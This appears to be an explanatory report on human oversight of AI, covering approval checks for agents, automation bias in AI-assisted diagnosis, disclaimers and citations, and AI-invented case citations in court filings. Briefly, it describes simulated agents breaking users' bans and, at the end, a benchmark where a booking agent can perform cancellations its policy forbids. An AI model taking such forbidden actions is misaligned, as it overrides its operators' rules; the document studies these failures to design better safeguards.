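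Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the experiment overstates the time that a user would save with a reliable agent. It also compared the recommended schedule only with a single final check. In the researchers' simulations, checks at random points performed nearly as well as the recommended schedule when there were about the right number of them, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions. The advantage for early errors favours reviewing a plan before any work begins. Users do seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them.

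The model counts only time, which makes it a poor guide to irreversible actions. It assumes that the user can have a bad step redone, which isn't true of a sent email. It also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but in 5 of 40 trials in the preliminary study, people failed to identify the error.

A simple rule relaxes both assumptions. A check just before an irreversible step is worthwhile when the chance of an earlier error, multiplied by the share of errors the user catches and the loss from an uncaught one, exceeds the time the check takes, with the loss also measured in the user's time. After eight steps at 99% reliability, the chance of an error is 7.7%. A ten-second check by a user who catches every error is then worthwhile if the loss is greater than about two minutes. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, the loss has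 to exceed about 16 minutes. Sending customer data to the wrong person easily exceeds both thresholds, so a check before sending an email can make sense even when the agent is reliable enough that the time-saving model would call for no checks. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Enforcing the wrong rule

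People may find it easier to choose a rule when they are responding to a real request. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Many agents offer "always allow" only for an entire tool, so permission to search a sales folder also covers the rest of the computer. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as allowing every search within the sales folder, and prompts the user again when the agent tries to search outside it.

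In a test with 16 people, participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary tool-wide prompts. The narrow permissions granted with ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions run without a prompt. This result is more promising for user-written rules than Yan's, but the study was small and measured which permissions people granted, not how often they stopped something harmful. A request outside the permitted folder still triggers an approval prompt, with the usual risk that the user clicks through it.

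ConLeash can also enforce outright bans. Users type a rule in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone else, and a language model translates it into a fixed rule that the program applies. ConLeash translated and enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. The other three were too vague. For example, "don't touch my photos" could forbid the agent to delete photos, edit them or even open them.

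A ban that the program translates too narrowly is more dangerous than one it can't translate, because the user has no reason to doubt it. In simulated sessions where the agent broke a user's ban, ConLeash caught the violation in 86% of sessions that used one outside service and 74% of those that used several. For example, it couldn't fully enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events, because its rule language couldn't distinguish outside email addresses from internal ones.

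Mistakes can also come from the model that decides which rule an action falls under. Yan built one that sorts an agent's tools into categories, then simulated "never" rules for each category. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%, and the user could still approve the referred actions. Yan had fixed the categories by hand for the experiment with people, so in a real product these errors would add to users' own.

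A badly chosen rule applies to every action it covers until somebody changes it, while a mistaken approval lets through only one bad action. Users usually notice when a rule is too strict. For example, a traveller whose assistant may never spend money will soon find that it hasn't booked a ride to the airport. A rule that is too permissive can go unnoticed for months, as Citigroup's loosened price threshold did, because the agent keeps working.

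Yan suggests showing users some of the actions a rule would cover before they save it, and turning repeated approvals for one recipient into a rule for that recipient alone. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. None of these ideas has been tested yet. Users also need a way to correct a rule when they discover a mistake in it. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined provide one, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke a permission they have granted.

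## Training and disclaimers against trust in wrong AI advice

A doctor may accept an AI's wrong diagnosis even after reading it in full, with the patient's details to hand, and after taking a course on how such systems go wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, is a more likely cause in this case than a screen that hides what an action will do or a large number of requests to approve, both of which can lead people to approve harmful actions. Researchers have tested two kinds of reminder against automation bias: training beforehand, and warnings or other cues shown with the answer.

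### A 20-hour course and three planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference sources, or both. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), these errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

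Assessors who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with altered advice, a loss of 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could mislead only those physicians, so the loss among them was probably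 larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it is harder to tell how much of the 14-point loss reflects automation bias. Some of it may reflect the absence of useful help, since a physician who recognised every error and ignored the advice might still have scored lower than one who had received a correct answer.

The trial also cannot show how much the course helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The course halved the loss if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, but made no difference if they would also have lost 14. Measuring its effect would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either correct or flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with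 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians with AI training.

Training might be worthwhile even if it does little to protect people against wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work suggests physicians may benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. A course could teach people to make better use of correct answers without making them much better at noticing incorrect ones, which is a different skill.

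### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

The missing comparison exists for training that teaches employees to recognise fraudulent emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. They randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of several forms of training, which appeared when an employee clicked a link in a simulated email.

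Trained employees fell for phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. This may justify a cheap course, but an attacker may need only one employee to click. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, compared with 31% for a supposed change to the vacation policy. The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the yearly security course and whether they clicked.

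About three-quarters of the training sessions lasted a minute or less, so the experiment is better evidence about training as organisations usually deliver it than about what an attentive student could learn. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

The study did not involve AI, and recognising a fraudulent email is a different problem from recognising a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A 20-hour course is also much more substantial than a page that appears after a mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training works because people have completed it, and many organisations record training by completion. Law firms rely on similar courses and policies to keep invented citations out of court filings. Ho and colleagues recommended focusing more on technical measures, such as password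 managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. These check the site's address every time, whether or not the user is suspicious.

### What experience adds

Years of practice might protect doctors better than a course. In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

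Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists handled wrong suggestions better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, only slightly more than beginners, which suggests that a short course may not protect people as well as long experience does.

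The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the readings had no consequences for patients and the AI's error rate of 30% was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. With a lower error rate, radiologists would see fewer mistakes but might be more likely to accept each one, because they would have less reason to be suspicious of the AI.

Like the trial in Pakistan, this study compared wrong advice with right advice. A small eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review instead compared AI-assisted doctors with the same doctors working alone. Ten readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many scans that the AI got wrong, so this result too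 is evidence that the effect exists but doesn't show how often it occurs.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians trusted an AI's wrong classifications of patients and did not use the information available to them to override it. In the second experiment, they didn't notice that the treatment did nothing for either group of patients. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A label that only identifies advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to make doctors more careful.

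The order in which doctors receive information may matter more. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Software can enforce the better order by hiding the suggestion until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Unlike advice to think independently, this workflow constraint doesn't depend on the doctor's self-discipline, but it controls only what happens before the doctor sees the AI's answer.

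### General disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. These notices are easy to add, but Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the standard warning as without it. In another, a countermeasure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

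A disclaimer shown with every answer does not show which answers are wrong. Users who took it seriously would have to check every answer or trust all of them less, and trusting them all less can make users' decisions worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little, but if they were already dismissing correct suggestions, a disclaimer that lowered their trust in every answer would have led them to dismiss more.

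Making the notice more prominent may not help either, though the evidence is thin. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student's exploratory survey, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with the disclaimer in small type, in bold, at the top or absent. Its placement had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. This measure is questionable, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and only 3.40 in the highest-scoring condition. Some respondents commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, which would be a problem if it were common. The survey measured only stated trust, so it can't show whether anyone relied more on wrong advice as a result.

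More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. With such a description, users know which answers to check and don't have to distrust all of them. However, someone has to know the system's weak points first and update the description when the model changes.

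### Sources, explanations and contradictions

The best evidence on which cues help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones comes from an experiment with 308 American adults. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed each person an AI's answers to difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Some answers were right and others wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers recorded how often people submitted the AI's answer as their own.

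| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6, which is what a safeguard should do. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Removing explanations would therefore reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but it would reduce acceptance of right ones by more than twice as much. When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided.

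The best combination depends on how reliable the AI is and how harmful its errors are. If 900 of its 1,000 answers were right, adding explanations to sources would lead people to accept about 58 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones, at the rates in the experiment. That is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer is about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case for a drug dose but isn't for a trivia question.

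Sources can help only if they contain evidence against the AI's mistake and people read it. In this experiment, the links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong, but people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases. If the whole effect came from those who clicked, sources reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by roughly 36 percentage points, and the bigger problem was that most people didn't open the sources. When the AI gave sources but no explanation, people still accepted more than two-thirds of its wrong answers.

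People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil example, the AI answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. In this experiment, contradictions occurred in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. But Kim and colleagues did not add them deliberately, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Software could highlight contradictions where they occur, but developers can't rely on wrong answers to contain them.

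### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A source can have the opposite effect if it seems to support the error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

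With the AI's help, physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

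The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting citations. The difference depends on the physicians' own ratings, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The questions where a passage seemed to support the wrong answer may also have been harder. The study therefore gives reason for caution about citations, but it doesn't measure how much harm they cause.

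The physicians in this study had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, a practice the finding from Columbia supports, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers. Citations in this study and sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues look like the same safeguard, but the evidence behind them probably differed. A page that contradicts a wrong answer gives the reader a reason to reject it, whereas a passage that the AI retrieved to support its answer may contain the same misunderstanding. Software can ensure that an answer includes a citation, but this is weak protection if nobody checks that the passage supports the claim and applies to the patient.

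### Warnings about a particular answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more targeted reminder in a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy score and a red, amber or green signal based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

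This reminder worked, at least in a simulation. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points on each. The signal probably accounted for most of the gain, because the benchmark score was the same for every case, but the trial tested the signal and the score together, so this can't be confirmed from its results.

The signals may be less accurate for ChatGPT's own mistakes. Researchers had inserted these errors into its advice, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. But language models can misunderstand the same question in the same way, and three models that agree with a wrong diagnosis would mark it green. A doctor might then trust the diagnosis more than without a signal. The signals could also be used for an enforced constraint, with software withholding any answer marked red until a second doctor has reviewed the case. This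 would stop doctors from ignoring the warning, but every mistaken red light would delay useful advice.

### How often doctors follow wrong advice in practice

Experiments with planted errors need to include many errors because they measure what doctors do when the advice is wrong. The total harm also depends on how often the AI makes errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. In only 0.6% of observations, they were less accurate after using the AI, and improvements were more common. In 0.2%, they adopted an error the AI had made.

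*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations with patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program used to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from other notes did little better than chance, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But a doctor can adopt a wrong diagnosis and write it up in the usual way, and a few such cases would hardly change the notes as a whole.

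These results are compatible with strong automation bias. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors follow its wrong advice half the time, they make a mistake in only one case in 200. Patients may be better off overall, but a safeguard that relies on doctors to catch the system's errors still misses half of them.

### Editing a draft

Human review works much better for clinical notes. Doctors have long dictated these to speech-recognition software, and newer systems listen to a consultation and draft the whole note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

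A warning asks readers to be more suspicious of a text, while editing requires them to correct it. Ideally, they compare the draft with the recording or their memory of the conversation, which gives them evidence that the draft doesn't contain. Many dictation errors are also easy for a specialist to recognise. In one test, software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, which should look odd to any orthodontist. A plausible wrong diagnosis is much harder to catch, because checking it may take almost as much thought as making the diagnosis.

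Software can keep a draft out of the patient's record until somebody approves it, but if a doctor can sign the note with one click, the review becomes an approval prompt with more text. A professional editor whose job is to correct the note may do better than a doctor between appointments, but O'Kane and colleagues don't say who did the reviewing in the study they cite. A hospital could require a separate editor or check how often doctors sign drafts unchanged, though an unchanged draft may have been correct.

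Editing is also weaker against omissions, because an editor who reads only the note can see the invented sentences but not the missing ones. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI systems invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They found that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have caused major harm if nobody corrected them. That is about six serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Since a transcript is usually much longer than the note, a typical consultation probably produces more serious omissions than serious inventions.

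In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, this adds up to an hour and a half, which could use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

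## Court filings with invented citations

Looking up a cited case to confirm that it exists is far easier than checking a diagnosis. Yet courts have found invented citations and similar AI errors in more than 2,000 cases. Courts and law firms have responded mostly with reminders: professional duties, certificates of accuracy, firm policies, training and on-screen notices. Judges also punish lawyers after a faulty filing, but this prevents later ones only if other lawyers take heed.

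### How an invented case reaches a judge

An American case citation gives the parties' names, the volume and page where the decision appears, and usually the court and year. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks AI errors in court documents, explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that this fixed format makes fake citations easy for a model to generate. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

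Errors can also appear when nobody asks the model for research. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings, new tech tools aim to keep* (2026) describes a Maryland firm that found its cases in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, then used an AI system to edit the briefs. The firm said the editing introduced the errors. The Straits Times reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions.

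Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature on a federal court brief certifies that its claims are warranted by existing law. Once the lawyer files the brief, it is before the court, and only the court or the opposing side can catch an invented citation.

Opposing lawyers may not check the citations in a filing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on a law blog, describes a New York appeal in which judges rebuked opposing counsel for failing to report fabrications. One lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on other issues. Courts also cite invented cases. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order citing a nonexistent appeal decision after a law clerk used an AI tool.

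In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned them in June 2023. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The penalty was $5,000, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

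### What the count leaves out

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Nearly every entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track the wider universe of fake citations. The total is roughly

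N · e · d · w

where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, e is the share that contain invented material, d is the share of those that somebody catches, and w is the share of those catches that a court discusses in a decision. Only e is the error rate, and nobody has good figures for any of the four. If AI-assisted filings grew from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while the error rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the number of bad filings would double even though each filing had become safer.

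The count has been falling recently, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible. AI use among lawyers is probably still growing, so the decline suggests that at least one of the other three factors has dropped. A lower error rate would be good news, but the count could also be falling because the remaining errors are subtler and fewer people notice them.

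Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but by 23 November it held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier quarters. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate count in Canada has kept rising, from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026, though that count also lacks a denominator.

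A better measure would be to check every citation in a random sample of briefs each year. This would estimate the share of briefs that cite nonexistent cases, including those nobody had caught, but not the share in which AI caused the error.

In Vaquill's October count of the database, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and lawyers for 587. A law firm's policies and training can't reach people who represent themselves, whereas a check in the court's filing system would cover both groups.

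### Three signatures in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*

On 22 January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in Wyoming's federal court filed a motion in limine, a request for a ruling before trial on what the jury may hear. Two of the family's three lawyers came from Morgan & Morgan, the 42nd-largest American law firm by headcount (ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*). Eight of the nine cases cited in the motion were fictitious, according to Midpage's summary of the court's sanctions order, *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025).

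Rudwin Ayala, the lead counsel, drafted the motion with MX2.law, the firm's own AI platform. Legal AI Governance, an online tracker of such cases, reports that he asked the platform to add federal case law from Wyoming on the requirements for these motions. The motion carried the electronic signatures of T. Michael Morgan, who was to present the case at trial, and Taly Goody, the local counsel. Their signatures added no check because neither had received the motion before Ayala filed it, according to *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, 2025).

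The firm had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the platform in November 2024. Two months later, by Morgan's account, Ayala wrongly believed the platform was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs. Morgan told the court he would have required full verification had he known about the AI use, but that safeguard depended on Ayala telling him.

Judge Kelly Rankin raised the problem on the court's own initiative (order quoted in Lat, 2025). The lawyers admitted within days that their platform had "hallucinated" the cases (Morgan, Ayala and Goody, 2025, *Plaintiffs’ Response to Court’s Order to Show Cause*). On 24 February, Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. The judge held that lawyers must read the cases they cite (Bloomberg Government's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for ‘Hallucinated’ AI Citations*, 2025). Rankin also held that blindly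 relying on a colleague can improperly delegate that duty (Legal AI Governance).

| Response in February 2025 | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|
| Firm's message to all its lawyers about invented citations and their duty to verify | Reminder |
| Box that lawyers must click at the start of each session on the AI platform | Reminder, in the form of a soft block |
| Further training, which the firm was still discussing | Reminder |
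| Court's withdrawal of Ayala's permission to appear in the case | Enforced constraint on one lawyer |

The click box requires lawyers to acknowledge the platform's limits but not to look up any cases. It might have helped Ayala, who apparently didn't know about those limits. A hurried lawyer who already knows the risk could click through it, much as prescribers could get past the hospital alert by typing any reason. Because the firm controlled the platform, it could instead have had a program look up every citation before a draft left the system, but Morgan's declaration doesn't mention such a check.

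### Policies that lawyers did not follow

Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had an AI policy, training and a second review when it filed an error-ridden motion in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). The firm apologized to the judge and said that its lawyers had not followed the policy and that the second review had missed the inaccurate citations (CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them.

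Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion and said it was considering improvements to its training and review (Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations*, 2026). More training would be another reminder. A changed review could be a constraint if the firm's software blocked the release of a brief until a reviewer had opened every cited case, though this wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read them.

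An Illinois law firm had weakened its safeguard before one of its briefs included invented citations. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the firm once required approval from its IT department and leadership before lawyers used AI in a brief, but by the time of the error it required only that they meticulously review the output. A partner used ChatGPT and didn't verify the result, knowing that other partners would review the brief. The lead counsel didn't regard checking cases as part of his final review, so each could assume that somebody else had done it. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Another court had already sanctioned her for AI-generated citations, and she had published an article on the dangers of unverified AI.

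These failures show that experienced lawyers at well-resourced firms can miss errors that a lookup would expose. They don't prove that policies and training are useless, because the errors those measures prevent go unreported, as with Citigroup's soft blocks.

Direct warnings from a judge can fail as well. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain himself, he filed a response with another false citation, then a reply brief with one more. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Repeated AI reviews add little if none of them includes checking the citations against court records.

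### Certificates and pop-ups

Many courts now require lawyers to certify that they have verified their citations. Florida amended its rules in 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing represents that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate. The state's filing portal also displays a pop-up that repeats the rule and lists the possible sanctions, according to EIN Presswire's *E-Filing Portal adds AI certification reminder for court filings*. The portal's managers had declined a similar proposal in 2024. The notice appears at a sensible moment, just before the document is filed, but it doesn't check any citations.

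From January 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they don't comply, the court may strike the document or dismiss the appeal. A Pennsylvania committee is also considering a verification rule (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*). A clerk can easily reject filings without a certificate, but can't tell from a certificate whether anyone checked the authorities and quotations.

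National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that disclosure rules add nothing practical to Rule 11, which reckless lawyers already violate, and that courts discover violations only after filing. This argument is persuasive for lawyers but weaker for people representing themselves, who may never have heard of Rule 11 and may learn from a disclosure rule that AI invents cases. The article also cites the rising number of incidents as proof that the rules aren't working, but a raw count can't show that. A fair test would compare random samples of briefs from courts with and without the rules.

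### What a lookup would have caught

A program can check whether a case exists. Hicks describes a free tool from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Commercial services can also flag decisions that later courts have overturned. Checking whether a case supports the lawyer's point still requires careful reading.

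Applied to the cases above, an existence check would have caught most of the errors in some filings and none in others:

| Filing | Reported errors | What an existence check could flag |
|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | 8 of 9 cases nonexistent | All 8 |
| *Flycatcher*, first brief | 14 of 60 cases nonexistent, some false quotations | The 14 cases |
| Illinois brief | 1 nonexistent case, 14 instances of cases cited for points they don't support | The nonexistent case |
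| Sullivan & Cromwell | 1 nonexistent case, misquotations and misdescriptions | The nonexistent case |
| Louisiana motion | 7 false or misrepresented quotations | Probably none |

A hard block would have stopped the first four filings, since one missing case is enough to block a filing. But a lawyer could then delete that case and file the rest. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the judge called this a coverup. A program could also search each cited decision for the words quoted from it, which might have caught some of the Louisiana errors.

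The check can fail if its records include a fake case. Castel attached one of the fake decisions from *Mata* to his own opinion as a warning, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that both Westlaw and Lexis then imported its full text. The companies removed it within days, but until then a lookup might have wrongly confirmed that the case existed. A fake citation can also combine an invented name with the volume and page of a real case, so the program has to compare the names too.

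No known court, firm or filing system blocks a document until its citations pass an automated check, so there is no evidence of how well such a block works. A firm might use one without announcing it. The commercial checkers that The Daily Record describes flag suspicious citations for a lawyer, who can ignore the flags. The Maryland firm stopped using its AI tool to edit documents that contain citations. This would be an enforced constraint only if the firm's software prevented that use.

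### Access, deadlines and responsibility

The lawyers in *Mata* had no access to Westlaw or Lexis, and their cheaper subscription did not fully cover federal cases (Lat). Small firms and self-represented people might therefore struggle to satisfy a verification rule. Free lookup tools partly solve this problem, but the website checks one citation at a time and the bulk version is aimed at developers. If courts ran the check themselves, filers could find out which citations had failed without a subscription, though they might still need one to learn whether a real case remained good law.

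False blocks are a harder problem. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York court distinguished fabricated cases from real cases cited with the wrong page, volume or name (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, 2026). A simple lookup could flag both. If it failed to recognise one genuine citation in 200, because of a typing error or a gap in the database, a brief with 30 genuine citations would have a 14% chance of at least one false flag, and a brief with 60 would have a 26% chance. With a hard block, a false flag minutes before a deadline could mean that a client loses the right to be heard because of a misplaced digit.

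A court could avoid this by accepting the brief on time but keeping it from the judge until the filer had corrected each flagged citation or supplied a copy of the case. That would still enforce the check while sparing the filer the kind of harmful delay that blocked prescriptions caused in the hospital trial. It would also create work for filers. Florida's portal handled more than 1.8 million submissions in January, according to EIN Presswire. If a tenth of them cited cases and 14% of those received a false flag, filers would have to clear up about 25,000 submissions a month.

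Some lawyers object that verification is their personal duty and that an automated check would encourage them to neglect it. The risk is real, because a brief that passes may look verified when the program has confirmed only that its cases exist. But a court can run the check and still hold the signer responsible for reading the cases. Relying on personal responsibility alone also lets a lawyer's mistakes harm other people. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client before ordering the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 of another attorney's fees and costs.

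## Written instructions and programmed checks for booking agents

Companies write rules into an AI agent's prompt for much the same reason law firms write AI policies for their lawyers, and a model, like a lawyer, can overlook a rule. Simulated airline bookings offer some of the best evidence on what a programmed check adds to such instructions. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, and researchers can compare the final booking records with the correct ones instead of relying on the agent's report.

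### A forbidden cancellation that succeeds

The bookings come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. In each of its 50 airline tasks, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools to look up, change and cancel reservations. The policy allows a cancellation only under certain conditions, which depend on the fare, the time of booking, insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The cancellation tool checks none of these conditions. It cancels any existing reservation if the request is well-formed, so the policy is only a reminder to the model.

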